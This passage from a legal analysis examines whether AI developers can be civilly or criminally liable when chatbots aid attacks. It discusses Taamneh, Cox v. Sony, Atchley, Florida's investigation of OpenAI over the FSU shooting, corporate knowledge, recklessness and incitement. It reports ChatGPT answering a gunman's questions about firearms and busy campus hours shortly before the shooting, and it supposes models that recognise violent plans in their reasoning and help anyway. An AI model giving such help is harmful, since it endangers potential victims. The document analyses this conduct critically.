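*Taamneh* also left open some grounds for liability. A provider of routine services could be liable for supplying them in an unusual way. A seller could be liable if its product is so dangerous that giving it to a terrorist group amounts to aiding a foreseeable attack, as FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* points out. A plaintiff might argue that a model with expert knowledge of weapons is such a product, and would cite the developer's own tests of its capabilities. Help so extensive that it supports everything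 a group does could also be enough for liability. Justice Jackson wrote separately to stress that the decision was narrow and rested on the allegations in one complaint.

On the same day, the Court relied on *Taamneh* to dispose of the companion case *Gonzalez v. Google*, so it did not decide whether Section 230 protects recommendations.

### Gun makers and internet providers

The Supreme Court applied the same principles to physical products in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided dealers' illegal sales to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their guns, with an exception for makers that knowingly violate gun laws. Mexico argued that this exception applied because the manufacturers had aided and abetted the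 dealers' illegal sales.

Justice Kagan rejected the claim for a unanimous Court. An ordinary merchant does not become liable merely by knowing that some customers will misuse her goods. Mexico said that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law, but its complaint did not name those dealers, and the manufacturers sold to distributors rather than directly to dealers. The Court concluded that Mexico had plausibly alleged only "indifference". It added that even knowingly supplying a rogue dealer might not be enough by itself.

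Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not imposed tighter controls on dealers and had designed some guns to appeal to cartels. The Court treated the missing controls as another failure to act and reasoned that law-abiding customers might like the designs too. Courts would probably respond the same way to an aiding-and-abetting claim that a developer's filters were too weak or that its model was too capable in chemistry.

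The Court contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction it had upheld in 1943, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By weight, he bought at least 300 times as much as a typical doctor. The pharmacy also gave him discounts and pressed him to buy, despite official warnings. Selling morphine to doctors was lawful, but the pharmacy was guilty because of how it treated this customer.

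In March 2026 the Court went further in a copyright case, *Cox v. Sony*. Cox Communications provides internet access to millions of people. A monitoring company notified it of more than 160,000 instances in which subscribers' connections were linked to alleged infringement, such as illegal music sharing (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, 2026). Cox issued warnings and suspended some service, but music companies argued that it had done too little, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount (Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026), but the Supreme Court then ruled that Cox was not liable at all.

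Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can show that intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or that the service was tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Cox was therefore not liable merely because it had notice of particular infringing accounts and kept serving them. According to Ochoa, the ruling seems to end a standard that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which knowledge of infringement plus a material contribution to it was enough for liability.

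Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's new rule. According to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, she relied on *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* and would have kept liability for aiding and abetting in copyright law. She also worried that the rule would weaken the incentives Congress had given internet providers to act against infringers.

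### Whether *Cox* applies to terrorism claims

If *Cox* applied to the Anti-Terrorism Act, a developer could knowingly keep answering a terrorist's questions and not be liable to his victims, as long as it had not encouraged attacks or designed its service for carrying them out. General-purpose chatbots are plainly not tailored to terrorism. Although a chatbot may tailor an answer to one person's request, the *Cox* test applies to the service the company sells.

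Developers can reasonably argue that *Cox* should apply to claims of aiding terrorism. Justice Thomas wrote both *Cox* and *Taamneh*, and both cases concerned companies that offered a general service to the public, learned of misuse and did not stop it. Justice Sotomayor's opinion treats the copyright question as part of the same body of law. A developer could say that if more than 160,000 notices did not make Cox responsible for its subscribers' infringement, a few warnings about one account should not make the developer responsible for a bombing.

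But the two rules have different sources. The copyright statute has no provision on when one party is liable for contributing to another's infringement, as Crouch (2026) notes in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, so the justices had to decide how far a judge-made rule should reach. For terrorism, Congress wrote the rule itself, using the words "knowingly providing substantial assistance" and naming *Halberstam* as the model. It also declared that it wanted victims to have the broadest basis for relief that the Constitution allows. A court that demanded inducement or a tailored service would replace the word "knowingly" with a stricter test.

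The argument from the statute is stronger, and it fits the Court's reasoning in a June 2026 case in which plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had built a surveillance system that Chinese authorities used to find and torture them. The Court dismissed their aiding-and-abetting claims under two older human-rights statutes by six votes to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*. One of its reasons was that only Congress can create such claims. Congress did so in the Anti-Terrorism Act. Still, *Cox* and the Cisco case suggest that the present Court will read aiding-and-abetting rules narrowly where the wording allows.

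### Drug companies, banks and crypto exchanges

Since *Taamneh*, lower courts have had to decide when businesses can still be liable under the Anti-Terrorism Act. Most of the leading cases concern money. In July 2025 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank*, a suit over roadside bombs in Afghanistan. The defendants included banks that had served fertilizer companies whose products ended up in the bombs. The court accepted that one bank might have been generally aware of its indirect role, but it found the connection to the attacks tenuous and said the plaintiffs had not alleged that the bank wanted to assist them. It added that the claim would have been much stronger if the bank had treated these companies differently from its other clients.

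The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Atchley* in January 2026. The victims allege that pharmaceutical and medical-equipment companies won contracts from Iraq's health ministry by paying bribes of about 20 percent and supplying extra goods off the books. Jaysh al-Mahdi controlled the ministry and allegedly used the money and drugs to pay for attacks on Americans. One company allegedly handed over $3.7 million worth of a haemophilia drug in a single transaction. The companies' agents signed contracts in a building where armed fighters walked the halls and "Death to America" slogans hung on the walls.

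Pillard found a sufficient link because the bribes and the attacks took place in the same years and largely in the same city. The victims did not have to trace a particular bribe to a particular attack. The bribes were also an unusual way of doing business, which distinguished the companies from the platforms in *Taamneh*. The court held that a defendant must at least know that its help will be used for terrorist acts or will make them materially more likely. Knowing that the help goes to a terrorist organization is not enough, but the victim need not prove that the defendant wanted the attacks to succeed.

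The companies asked the Supreme Court to review the case in August 2026. AstraZeneca's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which 21 companies filed jointly, argues that the decision conflicts with *Ashley* on two points. According to the companies, the Second Circuit does not infer a link from the fungibility of money alone, and it requires intent to further terrorism when the link is weak. They also say the US government had encouraged them to supply the ministry, and that the alleged bribes were standard discounts and commissions. Fisch and colleagues see a milder conflict. They say different facts largely explain the different results, though the D.C. Circuit may be more receptive to claims with a looser connection to an attack.

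Judges in New York have allowed some claims against financial companies to proceed. In February 2025, one allowed victims of the October 2023 Hamas attack to pursue claims against Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and in September another allowed a suit against the bank BNP Paribas. According to Evangelista and colleagues, the judges did so because public information or government sanctions had plausibly made the defendants aware of their indirect role in terrorism, and because the defendants had allegedly taken affirmative, unusual or intentional steps, such as knowingly disregarding US law.

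These victories may not last. In March 2026 a different New York judge dismissed another suit against Binance, *Troell*, because the plaintiffs could not show a definable link between the company's conduct and the specific attacks, though they may amend their complaint. The judge in the Hamas case has let Binance renew its request for dismissal in light of *Ashley*.

For developers, the disagreement between the two appeals courts probably matters less when a model gives operational help, because an answer about a particular target can be matched to the attack on that target, whereas money is fungible. It matters more when a group uses a model for translation or accounting, which supports the organization but has no obvious connection to any one attack.

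### Recommendations and composed answers

A plaintiff suing a developer will want to avoid the part of *Taamneh* that treated algorithms as passive. The best argument for doing so has five premises:

1. In *Taamneh*, other people had made the content, and the algorithms only matched it with viewers.
2. A chatbot's answer does not exist until a user asks for it, and the developer's system composes it.
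3. The answer depends on what the request means. If a user describes a target and a fault in his plan, the answer may correct that fault, so the system is not agnostic about content.
4. Supplying the answer is therefore an act, while the platforms' alleged fault was mostly a failure to remove what others had posted.
5. If the attacker uses the answer in his attack, the link is direct, and *Taamneh* then allows a weaker showing of knowledge.

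It would follow that a developer can be liable on facts that would not be enough against a social media company.

Developers can accept much of this and still reply that their service treats all users alike. Every user gets the same model under the same rules, and the answers vary with the requests. In *Ashley* and *Atchley*, "unusual" conduct meant departing from the way the business ordinarily dealt with customers. A terrorist who gets an answer written for him is getting the same service as every other customer. Nobody at the company negotiated with him, whereas the drug companies' agents allegedly did negotiate in Baghdad.

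The calculator comparison understates the developer's role, because developers train models to refuse some requests and answer others, and a calculator's maker makes no such choices about content. Lawfare observes that *Taamneh*'s description of passive platforms resembles a common carrier, such as a phone company, which must serve everyone on equal terms. That description fits a chatbot poorly. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also evidence that the developer tried to prevent attacks, which makes it harder to call the developer's participation culpable.

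On balance, the plaintiff's argument is persuasive up to the fourth premise. Composing a plan for someone looks much more like helping him than leaving his video online does. The fifth premise helps the plaintiff less than it seems to, because even if a weaker showing of knowledge is enough, the plaintiff must still show some. The Act requires the defendant to help "knowingly", and even Hamilton, whose knowledge was limited, had lived with the burglar for years. No court has yet decided whether a model's processing of a conversation could count as the developer's knowledge, a problem that also arises in criminal law.

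### The stranger and the designated customer

The stranger case usually fails before a court reaches these questions, because no designated group was behind the attack. But if the stranger were an ISIS member sent by the group to attack Americans in Istanbul, and he used the chatbot's answers to choose his route and time, the victims could meet the condition about designated groups and show a direct link between the answers and the attack.

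The plaintiffs would still have trouble proving knowledge. If the developer had previously found ISIS members among its users, a court might find that it was generally aware of playing some role in the group's activities, as in *Taamneh*. But it would still not have known about this user or his plan, which would put it in the same position as the merchant in *Smith & Wesson*. The claim should fail under existing law, even if the attack could not have happened without the model's answers.

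In the designated-customer case, the result depends on whether the staff knew who the customer was and how he would use the company's help. If they had no idea that he belonged to a terrorist organization, the claim fails for the same reason as in the stranger case. If they knew who he was but thought he was only translating letters, the company may have committed a crime under § 2339B, yet his group's victims could still lose a civil suit. The victims would have to connect the company's help to the attack that injured them, and knowing that a customer is a terrorist does not by itself mean knowing that he will use the help for terrorism.

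The company faces a real risk of liability if employees read conversations in which the customer plans an attack for the group and leave the account open. The company would point out that *Taamneh* found no duty to cut off customers, and that *Smith & Wesson* doubted whether knowingly supplying a lawbreaker is enough. But the platforms in *Taamneh* hosted posts unconnected to the shooting, and the gun makers in *Smith & Wesson* dealt with unnamed dealers through distributors. The company here would know the customer and what he was planning, and its model would give him new help with the plan each time he asked. A claim on those facts would probably survive a motion to dismiss in either the Second or the D.C. Circuit, unless the court decided that *Cox* applies.

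## Criminal aiding and abetting, and what a company can be said to know

The Anti-Terrorism Act lets victims sue a helper only when a designated foreign group was behind the attack, and § 2339A does not cover most shootings. State criminal law has neither limit and punishes people who help a murderer whatever his motive. Florida is now investigating whether its version of that rule applies to OpenAI. This appears to be the first criminal investigation of the company, according to Caputo (2026), *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting*.

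### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men who worked at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded five or six other people (reports differ). Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, with two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder. They intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The trial will not start until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*), so no jury has yet weighed the evidence.

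The Florida Phoenix, a news site, reviewed more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT. According to Caputo, Ikner used the chatbot as a confidant for about a year. He uploaded pictures of himself and asked whether he looked fat or ugly, told it that he felt worthless, and wrote the night before the attack that God had left him behind. On the day of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, how Florida punishes school shooters, and how many victims it takes to attract national news coverage. He also asked about firearms and when a campus building was busiest. ChatGPT answered, and the last exchange was about three minutes before the shooting.

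OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers, that the same information was widely available online, and that the chatbot did not encourage anything illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. The company also says it identified the account after learning of the attack and then told the police, as WPTV reported in *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*.

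Prosecutors and OpenAI could both be describing the conversation accurately. Each answer may have been available in a manual or on a website, but anyone who read the whole conversation might still have been alarmed. According to CyberScoop, one victim's family alleges in a civil suit that the questions, taken together, gave reason to fear that Ikner planned to hurt people and might target the university.

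### The investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a civil inquiry into OpenAI in early April 2026 and a criminal investigation on 21 April. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Uthmeier's prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on cooperating with the police and reporting crimes. The request covers 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, a year after the shooting, and includes the date of every policy change. Prosecutors also want lists of managers and of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last of which is the day of the shooting. He described a second subpoena for Ikner's account information.

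The list his office published does not include safety-test results, reports of earlier incidents or messages between executives. Those would probably reveal more about what OpenAI knew than a policy manual would, so prosecutors may need to ask for them later.

The office soon extended the investigation to the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. In September, Uthmeier said the office was still examining how much executives knew and how involved they were (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). As of 5 December 2026, there is no public report that the state has charged OpenAI or closed the investigation.

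### "If ChatGPT were a person"

Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal to it if someone then commits or attempts the crime. A principal is as guilty as the person who carried out the act. Uthmeier said that a human in ChatGPT's place would face a charge as "a principal in first-degree murder", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

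On its face the rule seems to cover any help at all, but the helper's state of mind matters too. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that he consciously intended the crime to happen, and that he did or said something that he meant to assist it and that did assist it. Getting from there to a charge against OpenAI takes three premises:

1. ChatGPT's answers helped the gunman.
2. A person who gave those answers would have had the guilty mind that murder requires.
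3. OpenAI is in the same legal position as that person.

Prosecutors could probably prove that the answers helped. OpenAI's point about public sources matters less here than in a civil suit, since a lookout is guilty of aiding a crime even if no police officer comes by. Some answers, such as those about how Florida punishes school shooters, gave the gunman nothing he could use in the attack, but a single useful answer would be enough.

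Whether a person who gave these answers would have had a guilty mind depends on what that person knew about Ikner. A librarian who answered only the question about busy hours would be innocent, as would a shop assistant who answered only one about firearms. Uthmeier seems to have in mind someone who read everything, like a friend who had listened to Ikner for a year, heard him ask about a shooting at his own university, and then answered his last question. In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026), who teaches criminal law, also finds it easy to see how a person who gave these answers could be an accomplice.

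However, a friend who only suspected an attack and kept talking would be reckless, which is not enough, because a principal to murder must intend the crime. Jurors might infer intent from the timing of the last answers, or they might believe the friend had not taken the attacker seriously. Uthmeier is probably right that prosecutors would charge this friend with murder, but it is less clear that they would win.

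The comparison may also overstate how much information ChatGPT had. Unlike a friend, who remembers last night's conversation, a chatbot may answer without access to earlier conversations, depending on the product and its settings. Investigators would therefore need to establish what text the model's input contained when it gave each answer.

The third premise is the weakest. Uthmeier is right that charging corporations with crimes is not new, but in those cases a human employee had the guilty mind. He finds a guilty mind here by imagining ChatGPT as a person, which he accepts it is not, and then assigns that guilty mind to OpenAI.

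A prosecutor could reply that ChatGPT does work that employees used to do, so the law should treat it as an employee. Just Security considers this possibility and cites a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. But the customer's claim was for careless misinformation, so the tribunal did not have to find that the chatbot knew or intended anything, whereas a murder charge depends on such a finding.

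OpenAI could not avoid criminal liability just by showing that it had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' antitrust conviction even though the purchasing agent responsible had disobeyed his instructions, but that agent was a person who understood what he was doing.

Prosecutors must therefore look for the guilty mind among OpenAI's staff. Uthmeier told reporters that his office would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Evidence of what staff knew and designed could support a charge of aiding and abetting, but evidence that they should have done more would show negligence, which cannot make anyone a principal to murder. In September he proposed a new statute for companies whose chatbots aid crimes, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The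 proposal suggests that he doubts whether the present law is enough.

### *Rosemond* and the indifferent merchant

The Supreme Court's main modern decision on criminal aiding and abetting is *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). It interprets federal law, so it doesn't bind Florida's courts on the meaning of a Florida statute, but it is the best guide to what a federal prosecutor would have to prove.

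Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana deal in which someone on his side fired at the buyers as they ran off with the drugs. It was unclear who had fired. Prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond was not the shooter, he had aided the use of a gun in a drug crime.

Justice Kagan wrote that a helper's affirmative step can further just one part of the crime, but his intent must cover all of it. Rosemond therefore had to know about the gun early enough to have a realistic chance of walking away. The trial judge hadn't told the jury this, and the Court sent the case back. For a developer, this timing rule means that learning about an attack plan after the model's last answer does not turn the earlier answers into intentional help.

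*Rosemond* is less clear about someone who learns of a crime in time to withdraw but doesn't care about it. Kagan treated a person who actively joins a scheme, knowing fully what it involves, as intending it. But in a footnote she left open what would prove the necessary intent for a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". Justice Alito, who dissented in part, complained that the majority had used purpose and knowledge interchangeably.

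A developer whose staff read a user's plan and let the model go on helping would be in much the same position as the gun shop owner. In Mexico's civil suit against gun makers, the Court doubted that knowingly supplying a lawbreaking dealer is enough by itself for aiding and abetting. But it has still not decided whether a merchant who knows about a particular planned killing aids and abets it by making the sale.

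### Backpage and FedEx

Defendants rarely admit their purpose, so prosecutors usually infer it from how the business treated its criminal customers. Just Security contrasts two federal prosecutions that show what kind of evidence matters.

Backpage was a classified-ad website that the Justice Department called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. In 2018 prosecutors charged seven people involved in the site under the Travel Act, which requires intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. According to the indictment, staff deleted explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing them, and coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules. The company also capped the number of alerts it sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. Two executives pleaded guilty and testified. In 2023 a jury convicted three others, but it convicted one of them,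 the co-founder Michael Lacey, only of money laundering.

A grand jury indicted FedEx in 2014 for delivering drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. Prosecutors alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned the company, and that it kept delivering for some pharmacies even after learning that their owners had been arrested. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the charges without explanation. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove intent. He had also asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

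The dismissal set no precedent, and FedEx's competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. The contrast is still useful. Just Security attributes the different outcomes to three features of the companies' conduct, and the last column of the table applies them to a chatbot sold for general use.

| | Backpage | FedEx | A general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of the help | Staff rewrote individual ads | Ordinary parcel delivery | Sometimes very detailed, but no employee writes it |
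| Who benefited from it | Mainly people selling illegal services | All customers, nearly all of them lawful | All users, nearly all of them lawful |
| Business strategy | Pursued the prostitution trade after a competitor left it | Online pharmacies were a small part of the business | Broad sales, with some training to refuse dangerous requests |

A chatbot differs most from FedEx in the first row. Detailed help from a person is good evidence of purpose, because he can hardly fit his advice to a crime without understanding what the advice is for. But the detail in a plan that a model writes for one user's target is no evidence that any employee understood what the plan was for. A personalised attack plan would therefore prove less about a developer's purpose than the edited ads proved about Backpage's, even though it would be the most shocking exhibit at the developer's trial.

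Other evidence could supply what is missing. A developer would look much more like Backpage if it had weakened its model's refusals to win customers who wanted help with crimes, or if staff had advised users on avoiding its filters. The sellers of WormGPT, who advertised the chatbot on hacking forums in 2023, would have had trouble claiming to be ordinary carriers. Companies such as OpenAI have a much better claim, and the Justice Department has said it generally does not want to hold developers of neutral tools responsible for other people's misuse.

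### What a company can be said to know

Courts work out what a company knows from what its people know. The rule that a company answers for its employees' crimes goes back to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), in which a railway's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured shippers. Under federal law, what an employee learns while doing her job generally counts as the company's knowledge, so if one safety reviewer reads an attack plan, the developer counts as knowing about it, even if she tells nobody.

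Some states follow the Model Penal Code, under which a company can usually be convicted of a serious crime only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated it. In those states, a junior reviewer's knowledge would not be enough to convict the company. This may be one reason Florida's prosecutors want organisation charts as well as policies.

When each employee knows only part of what matters, the collective knowledge doctrine lets a court add the parts together. In the leading case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. Banks had to report withdrawals of that size. The judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so prosecutors could combine one employee's knowledge of the rule with another's knowledge of the withdrawals.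 An appeals court approved the instruction.

Other courts have been wary of this. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that a jury could not combine what several innocent employees knew to find that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. Adding up fragments may show that a company had all the facts, but it is weak evidence that the company wanted a crime to succeed. The doctrine also combines only what people know, so a prosecutor cannot use it if nobody at the developer knows anything about a user.

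Wilful blindness requires more than carelessness or even recklessness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, so a prosecutor who must prove purpose needs other evidence of it.

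### Logs, flags and the model's own inferences

A developer that hosts its model may store millions of conversations that nobody has read. The company could find out what they contain, but none of its people know, so in law there is no knowledge to attribute to the company.

It is harder to say whether an automated flag gives a company knowledge. A flag usually means that software has given a conversation a high score for danger. If an employee then reads the conversation and understands it, the company has knowledge from that point. If nobody opens it, the staff know only that there is a queue of flagged conversations and that some of them are serious. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx even though its managers allegedly knew much more than this about particular customers.

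The accuracy of the flags could change that. Suppose software puts ten conversations a month in its most serious category, and nine usually turn out to contain real plans for violence. A manager tells staff to leave them unread so that the company can later deny knowing. That manager believes each conversation very probably contains a plan and is deliberately avoiding learning of it, which looks like wilful blindness. If the software flags 10,000 conversations and nine contain real plans, the manager does not believe that any particular one probably contains a plan. Leaving them unread might be reckless, but it is not knowledge of a particular user's plan.

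The model may also infer what a user intends. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, so a log could include the inference that the user seems to be planning an attack, followed by a helpful reply. That would look more like evidence of criminal knowledge or intent than anything else in the developer's records. Prosecutors would argue that the company delegated the conversation to its model and should be treated as knowing what the model inferred.

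Under existing law, this argument should fail. Courts attribute the knowledge of human agents to a company, and they can also blame and punish those agents. No American court appears to have extended this rule to software. The argument also has a factual problem, because a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable record of what produced its answer.

A court would more likely ask what the model's makers knew. Singapore's highest court did so in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over trading software that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. It looked at the programmer's state of mind, not the program's. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, similarly argue that automation does not rule out liability where the relevant knowledge existed at the level of design or policy. If engineers had learned from tests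 that their model often recognised violent plans and helped anyway, that would be important evidence that they accepted a risk from users in general. It would support a charge of recklessness better than a charge of aiding one killer.

### The stranger and the flagged account

In the stranger case, a charge of aiding and abetting fails. Nobody at the developer has read the conversation, so no employee can have intended the attack. Collective knowledge does not help the prosecution, because no employee knew anything about the attack that could be combined with what others knew. There is no wilful blindness either, because nobody suspected this user or avoided learning about him. OpenAI's case is of this kind if its description of the Florida State University conversations is right. The prosecutors' best hope of showing otherwise would be evidence that, before the shooting, an employee had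 seen the messages or refused to look at them.

In the flagged-account case, staff have read the plan, so under the federal rule the company knows about it. The company is still probably not guilty of aiding and abetting, because the model helped the user before anyone at the company knew what he wanted, and once staff knew, they ended that help by closing his account.

Staff also told nobody, but silence is a crime only where there is a legal duty to act, and American law imposes no general duty to report a crime that someone else is planning. Uthmeier argues that Ikner's questions should at least have triggered an alert to the police, but failing to send one does not make a company a principal to murder.

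If reviewers had understood the plan and left the account open for weeks while the model kept improving it, the developer would be in the position that *Rosemond* left undecided. A delay of only a few hours while managers discussed what to do would be very weak evidence of purpose. In the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the attacker had a second account. Staff who had dealt with the first knew that she might be dangerous, but unless someone realised that she had returned, they did not know that ChatGPT was still serving her.

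### Recklessness

A prosecutor who cannot prove that anyone at the developer intended an attack could instead accuse the company of recklessly causing deaths. In Florida the most likely charge would be manslaughter by culpable negligence, which, despite its name, requires a gross and flagrant disregard for human life. The prosecutor would not need to show that the company shared the killer's purpose, but would have to prove that the company's conduct caused the deaths. OpenAI's argument that the information was available elsewhere would matter again in deciding causation, as would the gunman's decision to shoot.

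The prosecutions of Ford and Marjorie Knoller, and the decision not to prosecute Uber over the Tempe crash, give a rough idea of how much evidence this takes. Ford was acquitted. The law that allowed the charge had taken effect only 41 days before the Pinto crash, so prosecutors had to show that Ford was reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars during those weeks, not just that the Pinto was badly designed.

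A developer can change a hosted model in an afternoon, so it would find it harder to argue in its defence that the product had already left its control. Leaving a known fault in place is arguably a new decision each day.

Uber was running the test and could have changed the car's software, but prosecutors charged only the backup driver, who later pleaded guilty. When a person's actions come between the technology and the death, and that person has plainly done something wrong, prosecutors tend to charge that person. In a chatbot case that person is a murderer, so prosecutors will be even more tempted to charge only him.

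Knoller's case is more useful to prosecutors because the California Supreme Court adopted a middle standard for murder, requiring that the defendant was aware of endangering someone's life. The trial judge had required her to know that her conduct was highly likely to kill someone, while the appeals court had required only that she disregarded a risk of serious injury.

Publishing a report that admits a model could help a killer should not be enough to meet the Supreme Court's standard, though a literal reading might suggest that it is. Knoller had specific warnings about two dogs, whereas a developer that publishes a risk assessment has usually taken some steps to reduce the danger. Admitting that misuse is possible is no better evidence of recklessness than a carmaker's admission that some drivers will crash.

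The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), a wounded student's civil suit over the university shooting, alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could produce dangerous outputs. Knowledge this general would not be enough for a criminal case. Just Security suggests that a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model for specific, imminent and serious harm, and chose not to adopt feasible and widely recognised safeguards.

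Ramsden and Loring point to a civil case in which a New Mexico jury recently found Meta liable. The jury heard evidence that the company knew of particular continuing harms to children, received repeated warnings about failures in its safety systems, kept the design choices that caused the harms, and misled the public. Ramsden and Loring think Florida is looking for similar evidence about OpenAI. The state's civil suit already alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

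For a shooting like the one in Tallahassee, the most damaging record would probably begin with tests, run before the attack, showing that the model keeps giving practical help after a user reveals a violent plan. Safety staff would have reported the fault, pointed to real incidents and proposed a fix that other companies already use. A named executive would have understood the report and rejected the fix because it would delay a release or annoy customers. The model would then have made the same mistake with the attacker, which the fix would have prevented.

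No public evidence establishes such a record at OpenAI. Before April 2025 the company knew that the Las Vegas soldier had consulted ChatGPT, but that was one earlier attack, compared with about 30 incidents in Knoller's case. A prosecutor investigating an attack in 2027 would have more evidence, because the company now also knows about the killings in Florida and British Columbia.

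## Incitement

A person can promote a crime by persuading someone else to commit it, without helping to carry it out. In the United States, the First Amendment protects much of this speech, because political speech often praises lawbreaking. Incitement is a narrow exception, limited to speech that is intended to produce immediate lawless action and is likely to do so. Britain's offence of encouraging terrorism is broader, since it can cover reckless statements and does not require an imminent crime.

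Incitement doctrine mostly limits how other laws apply. A prosecutor needs a crime to charge, such as inciting a riot, and an injured family needs a civil claim, such as negligence. If the case rests on words that urged violence, the defendant can argue that the First Amendment protects those words. The prosecutor or family must then usually show that the words were incitement or fell within another exception to that protection.

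### From *Brandenburg* to *Claiborne Hardware*

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed hooded men, some of them armed, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating crime as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

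The first part of this test concerns the speaker's aim, the second how soon the crime would follow, and the third how likely the audience is to commit it. A man who tells an angry mob outside a jail to drag a prisoner out now, and means it, meets all three. If he prints the same words in a pamphlet about what the town should do one day, the crime isn't imminent. If the crowd is a group of his amused friends, the crime isn't likely. And if he was joking and the mob took him seriously, he didn't aim to cause a crime.

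*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strictly the Court applies the first two parts. Police had just moved antiwar demonstrators off a street in Bloomington when Gregory Hess said loudly that they would take the street later. Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct. The Court reversed because at worst he had urged illegal action at "some indefinite future time". He hadn't addressed anyone in particular, and nothing showed that he intended immediate disorder. *Hess* made clear that "directed to" requires intent.

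*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) is closer to the suits against developers because it was a civil case. Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, were boycotting white merchants, and Charles Evers, an official of the civil rights group NAACP, warned a crowd that anyone caught shopping in the "racist stores" would have their neck broken. State courts held Evers, the NAACP and many others liable for the merchants' losses. The Supreme Court reversed. It accepted that listeners might have understood Evers as inviting violence, and that he might have been liable if violence had followed. But the trial judge had found no violence after that speech, and nearly all the violence before it came weeks or months after an earlier speech by Evers.

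### The mental state in *Counterman*

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned threats, but the opinion also explains why the Court wants proof of a guilty mind before a state punishes speech. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Colorado convicted him of stalking without having to prove he understood how frightening the messages were. The Supreme Court held that the state had to show at least recklessness, meaning that he knew others might take the messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway. Justice Kagan reasoned that people unsure where the legal line falls will also hold back lawful speech, and that requiring a guilty mind gives them some room for error.

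The opinion describes a stricter requirement for incitement. In both civil and criminal cases, the speaker must intend to produce imminent disorder, which Kagan took to mean purpose or knowledge. She acknowledged that a "clueless speaker", who doesn't understand what his words mean or will lead to, can cause the same harm, but the Constitution still protects him. The Court has therefore already considered incitement by someone without a guilty mind, and has accepted the harm to protect free speech.

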